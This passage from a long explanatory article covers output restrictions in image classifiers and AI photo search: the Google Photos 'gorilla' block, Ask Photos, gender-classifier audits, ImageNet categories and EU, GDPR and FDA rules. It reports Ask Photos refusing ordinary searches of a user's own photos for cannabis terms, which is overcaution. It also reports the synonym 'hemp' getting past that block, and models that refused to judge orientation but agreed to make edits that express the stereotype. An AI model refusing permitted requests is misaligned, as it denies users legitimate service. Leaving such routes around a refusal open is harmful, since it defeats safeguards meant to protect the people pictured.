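Critics mostly accept the removal as an emergency measure but object to its permanence. Google had promised longer-term repairs, but eight years later the block was still in place and had apparently widened, and the company was defending it as a judgement about benefit and risk. The Markup describes the problem as "patched over", and Gizmodo Australia complains more generally that technology companies fix the source of the outrage without changing the system.

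The removal may also have weakened Google's incentive to repair the model. Users cannot complain about an error they cannot see, and without complaints a team is likely to prioritize other work. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to prove. Google may have greatly improved its recognition of dark-skinned faces and kept the block anyway because the label's small benefit did not seem worth the remaining risk. It could have answered its critics by publishing error rates for people with different skin tones, without restoring the label.

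Removing the label also made the product worse for people with a legitimate use for it. Someone who returns from Rwanda with 300 pictures of gorillas must look for them by date or place. The empty result may also mislead users into thinking that the pictures are missing or that the search is poor. The inconvenience to each person is small, but it would be much larger if people relied on the blocked label. The same remedy has since been applied to [labels that describe people], including gender and emotion.

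### Searching with questions

Google Photos search no longer depends on single keywords. Since September 2024, users have been able to search with descriptions such as "Alice and me laughing". Google also began testing Ask Photos, which uses Gemini, the company's family of language models, to answer questions. It paused the expansion in June 2025 because of problems with speed and quality, according to a post by Aspinall in PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy*. By November it was offering the feature to more people again.

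Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes how the app now handles searches. It first shows a page of results, which is usually enough for a search such as "dog". For a harder question, such as what the user ate on a trip to Barcelona, Gemini continues narrowing the results in the background and may write an answer. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says Gemini can use a photo's time, place and faces, as well as AI-generated descriptions of what is happening in it.

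A language model writes descriptions from its whole vocabulary instead of a fixed list of labels. Removing "gorilla" from the old classifier in 2015 therefore does not guarantee that the word will stay out of the descriptions. Google would need a further control on the descriptions, the questions or the answers. It may have one, but its last known explanation of the ape block is the 2023 statement, and no controlled test of ape searches in Ask Photos appears to have been published.

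Users' complaints do not show whether the old block is still in place. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reported in June 2026 that Ask Photos often struggled to find photos of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, but the feature misses other animals too. In Android Authority's *PSA* (2026), a user with more than 400 pictures of birds says that a request for birds returned six.

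The closest evidence is a user's report in August 2026 that Ask Photos refused to search for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", and that the classic search failed as well. Searching for "hemp" brought up the user's cannabis pictures, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). Google had not replied to the outlet's questions. If the report is right, the app blocks certain search words but can still recognise what they refer to, so a synonym gets round the block. By contrast, Apple's photo search in 2023 accepted the word "gorilla" and found it on a roll of tape, but did not apply it to an animal.

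Blocking questions also does not control the words the software produces unprompted, such as the label that caused the problem in 2015. Google warns that Ask Photos may give "inaccurate or inappropriate answers". Google staff review those answers only when a user sends feedback or, rarely, to deal with abuse, so the person in the picture may again be the first to notice a mistake.

Google has tested two changes that could further weaken the old restriction. One automatically passes a classic search to Ask Photos if it finds nothing, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos might finally fix its most annoying search problem* (2026). A search for "gorilla" that found nothing would then go to Gemini, and the result would depend on whatever controls apply there. The other change would let Ask Photos act on the photos it finds. In *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*,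 Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) activated unreleased code that found photos, enhanced them and put them in a new album after a single request. It asked for confirmation before saving anything and then suggested sharing the album, so a misidentified picture could reach other people if the user approved the album without checking it.

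## Labels for people

Google removed "gorilla" because the word was insulting when the app mistakenly applied it to people. "Male" and "female" are ordinary words that most people use about themselves, but a classifier that returns only those two can still hurt people, because it has to give one of them to everyone, including people who are neither.

Several companies have sold gender classifiers as part of face-analysis services. A software developer sends in a photograph and gets back data about the face, such as its position, an estimated age and a gender. The developer decides what to do with the data, and the company that chose the labels usually doesn't know how they will be used. If the classifier labels a woman as a man, an advertising system might show her an advert for beard oil, while an access-control system might keep her out of a women's changing room.

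### A list with two entries

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten commercial services. Eight had a gender classifier, each with exactly two labels. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials. Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine" and called the category "gender appearance", which is a weaker claim about the person.

Some services also returned a score. Kairos gave one face 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female. Because the two scores add up to one, they cannot indicate "neither", the same problem the dog-breed classifier has with a picture of a bicycle. The winning label also always gets at least 0.5. Clarifai scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue at 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, and a developer who used only the label would have treated this near-tie like any other answer.

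Forced choice was the designers' decision, since the same companies' general image-labelling tools tested for each label separately. With those tools, one picture could get several labels that seemed to contradict each other, or none about gender. For example, Clarifai's labeller scored the picture with the statue 0.91 for "boy" and 0.904 for "girl".

### Accuracy by group in 2019

Scheuerman and colleagues then collected 2,450 public photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their own gender. They kept only clear pictures of a single face with at least three-quarters of it visible, which made the task easier than it would often be in practice. They ran them through four gender classifiers and counted a label as correct if it matched the hashtag.

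| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average accuracy | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

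The error rate for trans men was about 12 times the rate for the #man photographs. These figures describe one set of photographs and the services as they were in 2019. The hashtags overlap, because many trans men call themselves men. The published count behind Microsoft's 100% for women is 100 photographs, not 350.

As with the deleted CIFAR-10 classes, the zeros in the last row follow from the list of labels, so a better model could not change them. If q is the share of people whom neither label fits, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − q. On this collection, a classifier that never confused a man with a woman would still score only 57%. In ordinary use, a buyer who looks only at overall accuracy is much less likely to notice the problem. If one person in 200 is non-binary, the same classifier scores 99.5%.

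When a classifier must choose between "male" and "female", its choice can be close to arbitrary for someone who is neither. One agender person (having no gender) wore a T-shirt that read "not cis", meaning their gender differs from the one assigned at birth. Three services labeled this person "male" and Amazon's labeled them "female".

### Wrong choices, missing categories and unreadable ones

When a classifier labels a woman "male" even though one of its other categories fits her, more training data can help correct the mistake. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 faces. Error rates reached 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025). Training on more photographs of dark-skinned women can narrow such a gap. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training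 data also lacked trans people, which would explain part of the error rate for trans men.

A gender classifier that can only output "male" or "female" has no correct label for a non-binary person. Adding more training photographs doesn't fix this, because whoever labels them has to choose between the same two categories, so the classifier only learns to repeat the mistake more consistently. To fix it, the designer has to change the list of labels.

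A third fault arises when the category fits the person but the photograph doesn't contain the information, as is often the case with emotion, the standard example. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain scowl are angry and 40% are concentrating. The best possible classifier answers "angry" every time and is wrong about 40% of them. More photographs help a model estimate these probabilities, but they cannot bring its error rate on this scowl below 40%. The problem is worse in practice because the training labels often come from people who guessed the emotion from the picture. The classifier learns to predict their guesses, so it can match them very well and still be wrong about what the people in the pictures felt.

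Adding a missing category to a classifier's list can introduce a label that it cannot reliably assign from a picture. "Non-binary" describes how people understand themselves, and many non-binary people look like men or women to a stranger. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used InternVL2-8B, a language model that can also analyse pictures, to label people in AI-generated images as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". Of 5,675,715 people, it labelled 332 "nonbinary", about one in 17,000. Nobody can say how many it should have found, since the people were not real, but a label that rare is of little practical use.

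The "unclear" option did not cover non-binary people either. The researchers inspected a sample of the images in which the model had found no recognisable gender and saw people in shadow, tiny or blurred figures, infants and isolated body parts. The model abstained when the picture was poor, much as LumineticsCore does with a bad photograph of a retina. That reason to abstain would not apply to a sharp portrait of a non-binary person.

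### Recent audits

Classifiers still make more mistakes about some groups than others, even when one of the two labels fits. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that Amazon's gender classifier was about 7 percentage points less accurate for people with Down syndrome than for a comparison group, and Clarifai's was about 4 points less accurate. The gaps grew to 24 and 15 points when the researchers considered only predictions made with at least 99% confidence, so accepting only confident answers, as developers often do to avoid errors, would not have helped here. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents, so age probably contributed to the errors.

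*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested how well classifiers label the gender of faces made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. InsightFace correctly labeled 84.8% of the female faces generated as "happy" but only 28.5% of those generated as "unhappy". DeepFace correctly labeled 68.7% and 11.3%. Some of this drop may come from the generator, since it may draw a more masculine face when the prompt asks for an unhappy woman, and there is no real person's gender to check the labels against. With a newer version of the generator, InsightFace correctly labeled only 12.3% of the unhappy female faces.

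Multimodal language models, which accept text and pictures, can refuse a question that has no good answer. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models whether the person in each of 150 photographs was gay or straight. Both consistently refused. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, GPT refused 91% of the time and Gemini 92%.

Refusal is the right response, since sexual orientation cannot be read from a face. But the same models agreed to edit photographs to make the people in them look "gay" or "straight", which expressed in pictures the stereotype they had refused to state. Because such models can produce pictures as well as text, blocking one kind of answer leaves the others open. Refusal was also less reliable than deleting a label, since the models failed to refuse 8% or 9% of the comparisons.

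### What people say about being labelled

The most direct evidence on how trans and non-binary people regard this technology is an interview study by Foad Hamidi and colleagues, summarised by Scheuerman and colleagues. All the interviewees were concerned about what binary gender recognition could do to their safety, freedom and emotional wellbeing. Hamidi and colleagues also discussed how a trans woman might find it affirming if a machine recognised her as a woman. At 2019 error rates, however, there was a considerable risk that it would misgender her.

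The Instagram captions suggest how such an error might feel. One trans woman wrote that she had spent an hour getting ready, and then someone in a shop called her "sir". Three of the four services also classified her as male. A genderqueer user had asked people not to use "girl" or "she", and every service returned "female". However, these people were writing about their daily lives, and nothing suggests that they ever saw the labels. The researchers reasonably infer that a machine's mistake would hurt them in the same way, but they did not measure this.

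The Advocate, an American LGBTQ magazine, describes a study by the researcher Oliver Haimson in which trans participants viewed AI more negatively than other participants did. Many multiracial participants also had reservations. Haimson says that people who don't fit the standard categories of gender or race are sceptical of a technology "that's forcing everything into boxes". The study was about AI in general, so it is weaker evidence on gender labels than Hamidi's interviews.

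Others worry more about the consequences of a label. GATE's *Submission Gender Equality the Digital Space and the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from an advocacy group for trans people, cites news reports that Uber's identity checks repeatedly suspended trans drivers whose appearance had changed during transition. The checks compare a driver's face with an earlier photograph without labeling gender, but they also have only two possible results, pass or fail, and drivers who wrongly fail lose income until someone corrects the mistake.

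### "Person" in place of "man" and "woman"

In 2020 Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision, its service for businesses. The company told VentureBeat that the service would return a label such as "person" instead, because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance".

This reason is too strong if taken literally. The classifiers in the 2019 audit were right about more than 97% of the #man and #woman photographs, so appearance allows a correct guess about most people. But appearance doesn't show who the exceptions are, and an error is likely to hurt those people the most.

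Google's fix merges two labels into a broader one, "person". Because "person" is correct for everybody, the change prevents wrong choices between the two labels and also covers people whom neither label fits. However, developers with a harmless use for the narrower labels lose them, such as a picture library that wants to find photographs of women at work.

Removing "man" and "woman" stops an image labeller from assigning gender only if similar words are removed too, as with "gorilla" and "chimpanzee". Image labellers choose from thousands of labels, and Scheuerman and colleagues found that commercial services returned "aunt", "actress", "starlet" and "women's shorts", among others. Google's service had labelled a trans man with long wavy hair and red lipstick "lady", with a score of 0.864.

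### Microsoft's withdrawal of facial attributes

Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would stop estimating emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. These attributes became unavailable to new customers on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

The company gave three reasons for dropping emotion labels:

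- they raised questions about privacy
- experts do not agree on what "emotions" are
- the link between expression and feeling does not hold across different uses, regions and groups of people

The last two imply that emotion can't be read from a face. If a scowl goes with anger in one country and with concentration in another, a model trained in the first will misread scowls in the second. Retraining the model for each country would still leave errors, because people within a country also scowl for different reasons.

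Microsoft also worried that customers could use any of the attributes on the list to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. This risk comes from how customers use a label, so it exists even when the label is accurate. For example, an employer could use a correct estimate of someone's age to reject older applicants.

Scheuerman and colleagues wanted services to replace gender, which is not visible in a photograph, with visible features such as "beard" and "makeup". University of Colorado Boulder (2019) reports that they also suggested "long hair". They argued that a cosmetics advertiser should care more about who wears makeup than about who is a woman. But a developer can easily write a rule that treats everyone with a beard as male, which restores the deleted gender category in a cruder form. That may explain why Microsoft withdrew some labels that critics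 of gender classification had recommended.

Microsoft has since softened its position on such features. According to its *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, it has completely retired only emotion and gender. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and customers with a responsible use for them can request access. Treating "smile" differently from "happy" makes sense because a camera can record a smile but not happiness.

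Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft's promise to retire emotion recognition applied only to its Face service. For its other systems, Microsoft said only that careful analysis was needed. Some legislators have since banned emotion labels in particular settings, whichever company supplies them.

### ImageNet's categories for people

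Google and Microsoft changed what finished products could return, but the labels often come from the training data. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures that researchers have used since 2009 to train image classifiers. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English nouns, and searched the internet for pictures of each. WordNet contains slurs and many words for people, such as "philanthropist", that describe something a picture can't show.

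*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), by a team that included some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed all 2,832 of ImageNet's person categories in two stages.

| Stage | Who judged | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After excluding 1,593 "unsafe" categories | 12 graduate students | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After excluding 1,081 categories that are hard to picture | Online crowd workers | 158 | 133,697 |

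In the first stage, the students flagged a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, such as a racial slur, or if it could offend when applied to the wrong person, such as a religion or sexual orientation. The second group included "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". They did not grade how offensive a word was, and any doubt was enough to exclude it.

In the second stage, crowd workers rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 words with obvious answers and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. They kept categories with an average rating of at least 4, such as "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20), although the median was only 2.60.

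The paper describes a plan to delete the 1,593 unsafe categories from ImageNet. It only advises researchers against training models on the other 1,081, and lets them choose a different cut-off.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier is less accurate on categories that are hard to picture. They trained one on 143 categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest. The relationship was weak. One exception was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, which scored only 2.5 for ease of picturing. The classifier recognised it with 89% accuracy because the pictures mostly showed ancient objects, which it had learned to detect. High accuracy on a test set is therefore poor evidence that a category can be recognised from a photograph, because the test pictures may share the bias of the training pictures. For example,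 a search for people from the Bahamas brings up traditional costumes, and a model trained on the results might do well in tests but fail on almost every Bahamian in ordinary clothes.

The judgements were imperfect. Twelve students in one university department cannot represent everyone whom a word might offend, and the researchers invited the public to report other offensive labels. The crowd rated "daughter" 5.0, presumably because people find it easy to picture one, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. The review affected fewer models than one might expect from its numbers, because most researchers train on a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which describe people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player".

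### Finding unequal errors without the labels

Demographic labels also have a protective use. Buolamwini and Gebru found the high error rate for dark-skinned women only because they had recorded the gender and skin type of every face in their test. A company that refuses to record this information cannot check whether its product works equally well for everyone.

To find out which groups were under-represented in ImageNet, Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining pictures. For gender, the workers could choose "male", "female" or "unsure". The researchers decided that publishing these labels would be unethical. They planned instead to offer a website where users could request pictures with a chosen demographic balance without seeing any individual's label.

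Larger collections need automatic labels, which bring back the original fault. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a set of about 400 million images, trained its own gender classifier on pictures to which three multimodal models had given the same label. The options were "male", "female", "mixed" for groups and "unclear", which the audit acknowledges do not cover non-binary people. It can therefore measure how the collection treats apparent men and women, but it cannot detect bad treatment of non-binary people.

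For smaller tests, Scheuerman and colleagues recommend using photographs of people who have stated their own gender. A company can use such labels in its test data without including them in its product, so auditing doesn't require it to sell a gender classifier. The researchers advise caution about teaching models to recognise trans people, even to reduce errors, because a hostile government could use the same ability to find them.

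*Fairness through Feedback* proposes letting users correct the gender label a system gives them, since gender is a matter of self-identification. This works only where people can see their label, and someone walking past an advertising screen with a camera cannot. An app that can ask users for a correction could usually have asked for their gender in the first place.

### Descriptions for people who cannot see

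Microsoft made one exception to its withdrawal, keeping the retired attributes for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes objects to people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). Microsoft says the attributes can be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios". For example, a blind person may want to know who in a room is smiling or has grey hair, which a sighted person would notice at once.

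The exception makes sense because Microsoft cannot know what thousands of outside developers will do with a gender label, but it controls Seeing AI, which describes scenes to its user. If the user repeats a mistaken label, it could still embarrass the user and hurt the person described, but the app cannot lock a door or reject a job application.

An app could describe visible features and leave out gender, as in "a person with long hair, smiling". That is accurate more often, although some users may find it less helpful than "a woman". Longer descriptions are harder to write this way because English speakers usually refer to a person as "he" or "she". *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) warns that a model that processes voices but cannot detect gender may pick pronouns arbitrarily and misgender people more often. The paper's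 test therefore also records whether a model uses "they" or avoids pronouns. A designer who removes the gender label from a system that writes sentences also has to train it to use "they" or avoid pronouns, or it will keep choosing between "he" and "she" with less information.

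## How the law treats narrow outputs

Microsoft and Google voluntarily withdrew labels for emotion and gender, but the EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, now bans some labels that classifiers apply to people. The Act also exempts some systems with narrow tasks from its heavier duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, regulates an output according to how people use it. In US medicine, the FDA has been stricter about software that gives a doctor one answer than about software that gives a list of options.

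### Labels the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired sets of biometric data, or categorising such data in law enforcement. Article 5 also prohibits inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

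The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education applies however few labels a program can output. A call centre, for example, may not use a program that listens to its staff and outputs only "angry" or "calm". Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but appears on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's preamble separates emotions from visible expressions, much as Microsoft did, so software may detect a smile at work, provided nobody uses it to infer a feeling.

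The law does not ban classifiers from inferring gender, so one that can answer only "male" or "female" is still legal, though it may count as high-risk.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. These bans apply to systems that can generate almost anything, and they prohibit certain outputs without limiting a system to a short list of permitted ones.

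### Four conditions for an exemption

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists the four conditions for the exemption, and a system needs to meet only one. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission would apply them.

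| The system is intended to | What the draft guidelines require | Example that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | It organises or reformats data without judging its value | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | It refines the result without changing the conclusion | Flagging contradictions in a finished report |
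| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | A person properly reviews the case before the system's findings affect a completed assessment | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading |
| Perform a preparatory task | It supplies general material before the assessment and does not evaluate the case | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions |

The third condition favours a longer output. The European Commission wants such a system to flag each discrepancy and give information about it, because a flag alone gives a reviewer little to review.

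A system that meets one of the four conditions still cannot use the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation or reliability. Customs software that flags risky containers from their routing and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. A credit-scoring system evaluates a person's ability to repay, so it does not qualify, even if its only outputs are "good" and "bad".

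A provider cannot qualify for the exemption by requiring a person to approve each output. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting the system into small parts. If one module extracts facts from an application, another marks inconsistencies and a third turns the marks into a credibility rating, all three count as one system under the draft. The first module might qualify on its own, but it loses the exemption because the combined output influences a decision.

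### Two ways to sort a visa file

In one of the Commission's examples, a program scans the documents in a visa application, converts them to text and puts each in a fixed folder, such as "identity documents", "travel itinerary", "supporting evidence" or "translations". It also marks exact duplicates. This is a narrow procedural task, and the program can be exempt if it does not hide documents, rank them by value, assess credibility or suggest what to do next.

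If the program instead labels each document "useful" or "less useful", the European Commission would not treat this as a narrow procedural task, because the labels express a judgement about the evidence. The program would lose the exemption even though its output space is smaller, since a choice between two labels carries up to one bit per document, compared with up to two bits for a choice among four folders.

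The difference makes sense if an official has 40 documents and little time. The official may not read a bank statement marked "less useful", even if it is the applicant's best evidence, but can still find one in the wrong folder by opening every folder.

But officials may not open every folder. If an employer's letter fits none of the categories, the program may file it under "translations", where nobody looks for it. The exemption depends on the intended task. A provider that wants the task to remain harmless in practice should add a folder for documents the program cannot place.

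### Who decides, and from when

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Under Article 6(4), it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system, and show the documents to national authorities on request. If the provider is wrong, it may therefore face no challenge until an authority asks for the documents.

The Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 but produced only a draft, on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance company Secure Privacy, still called it a draft in late July but described it as the reference text for these decisions. A final version could change which systems count as high-risk.

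The Omnibus amendments delayed the Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The National Law Review reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

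AI has until 2 August 2028 to comply if it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply to this group. Diagnostic software such as LumineticsCore would probably belong to it, and having only two possible outputs would not exempt the software.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies under three conditions (Verfassungsblog, 2023): there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human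 intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so she sued the state.

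According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the loan application. In the terms used earlier, SCHUFA supplied f, the classifier's output, which was a probability, and the bank supplied g, the action.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

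The court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the protections that come with Article 22, including an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that treating the score as "a preparatory act" would risk circumvention of Article 22.

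Under the judgment, the legal status of a score depends on how heavily its buyer relies on it. Suppose two banks receive identical scores from SCHUFA. The first refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below its threshold. The second also examines payslips and savings, and refuses 45 of every 100. The score is probably an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but may not be for the second's, although SCHUFA's software produced both in the same way. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a credit agency can't know its own duties without knowing how its customers use its scores.

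The ruling did not outlaw credit scores, because one of the exceptions may apply. According to Michalsons, the court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether national law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

### Later ruling and proposed changes

A second case, C-203/22, concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets,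 it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had removed the change from a draft compromise. If that draft prevails, Article 22 will stay as it is.

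### Refusals that no applicant can change

Telling applicants what would have changed the result is most useful if they can act on it, but sometimes they cannot. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that give some people a fixed prediction, meaning an answer that no change open to them would alter.

They describe a person by a list of features x and write A(x) for the changes that person could make. Savings can rise, for example, while age can only increase and past events stay the same. If f(x) = 1 means approval, the useful changes are

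Recourse(x) = {a in A(x) : f(x + a) = 1}.

When this set is empty, the refusal is fixed.

Suppose a lender puts each applicant in a savings band from 0 to 3 and scores them by doubling the band number, adding one point for each year in their current job (up to three), and subtracting five points if they have ever defaulted on a loan. It approves anyone with at least six points.

| Applicant | Points now | Most points possible | Result after every possible improvement |
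|---|---|---|---|
| Savings band 1, one year in job, no default | 3 | 9 | Approved |
| Savings band 1, one year in job, past default | −2 | 4 | Refused |

The second applicant could save more and stay in the same job for ten years and still not get a loan, and the same is true of everyone else with a past default. Lawless and colleagues call this a confined region, a range of features in which every prediction is fixed. The lender never wrote a rule against people with a past default, but the weights have that effect.

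Checking applicants one at a time can fail to reveal that some have no way to qualify. If the lender tests 1,000 existing customers and none has defaulted, more savings or a longer time in the job could reverse every refusal in the test. The lender would wrongly conclude that all future applicants have a way to qualify. Lawless and colleagues built a tool, ReVer, that searches whole ranges of feature values instead, as the aircraft solvers did with sensor readings. It needs only the model and a description of who might apply, so an outside auditor can use it without private records. It ran in seconds on real datasets, but it covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, as in the example.

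Fixed refusals can cause worse harm than the loss of credit. Lawless and colleagues cite a British model for allocating donor livers that reportedly excluded all young patients, however ill they were. But a fixed prediction can also be desirable. The designers of a filter that blocks malicious posts do not want a small change to get such a post through. A lender might likewise argue that a past default predicts another one, though that does not justify ignoring everything the applicant has done since.

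Article 22 does not require a lender to leave every applicant a way to qualify. The right to human intervention helps the second applicant only if the reviewer is allowed to override the score. A reviewer who corrects the data and runs the same model again will get the same refusal.

### One recommendation or a list

US medical law starts from a different concern, which is whether a doctor will think about the software's answer before acting on it. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from FDA regulation. The software must meet four criteria:

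1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

LumineticsCore fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs of the retina, so it would remain a device whatever form its output took. For software that works from written records, the form of the output can determine whether it is a device.

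The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) took the view that a single, specific output "directs" a doctor and so fails the third criterion. The agency based this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it thought more likely when software offers one answer than several. A list of treatments could pass, even if ranked by priority, but a risk score for a particular disease failed because the agency counted it as a specific output.

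The FDA relaxed this policy in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. A specific output still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

| Output for a health professional | 2022 version | January 2026 version |
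|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or not | Can avoid regulation | Can avoid regulation |
| One specific recommendation | Regulated as a device | Still a device, but no enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Long-term risk score | Regulated as a device | No enforcement in some cases, such as the risk of future heart disease |
| Urgent alarm, such as for sepsis | Regulated as a device | Regulated as a device |

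The table is for software that meets the criteria that don't concern its output. The urgent alarm is still regulated because a doctor has no time to review the reasons for it. Software that predicts heart trouble over the next 24 hours is regulated for the same reason, even though its output may look just like a long-term risk score.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation a significant departure and says that such software can now fall outside the definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has kept its reading of the statute and only declined to enforce it. The text of the guidance supports Covington's account, so the FDA could resume enforcement against software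 companies without any change in the law.

### When is only one option appropriate?

Covington points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and the agency's examples make the condition hard to apply. One example is a program that assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical spine specialist, which is close to a "refer" or "do not refer" verdict. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists this program as failing only the third criterion and having one clinically appropriate output, so the FDA would not oversee it. The FDA would still oversee a similar program for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

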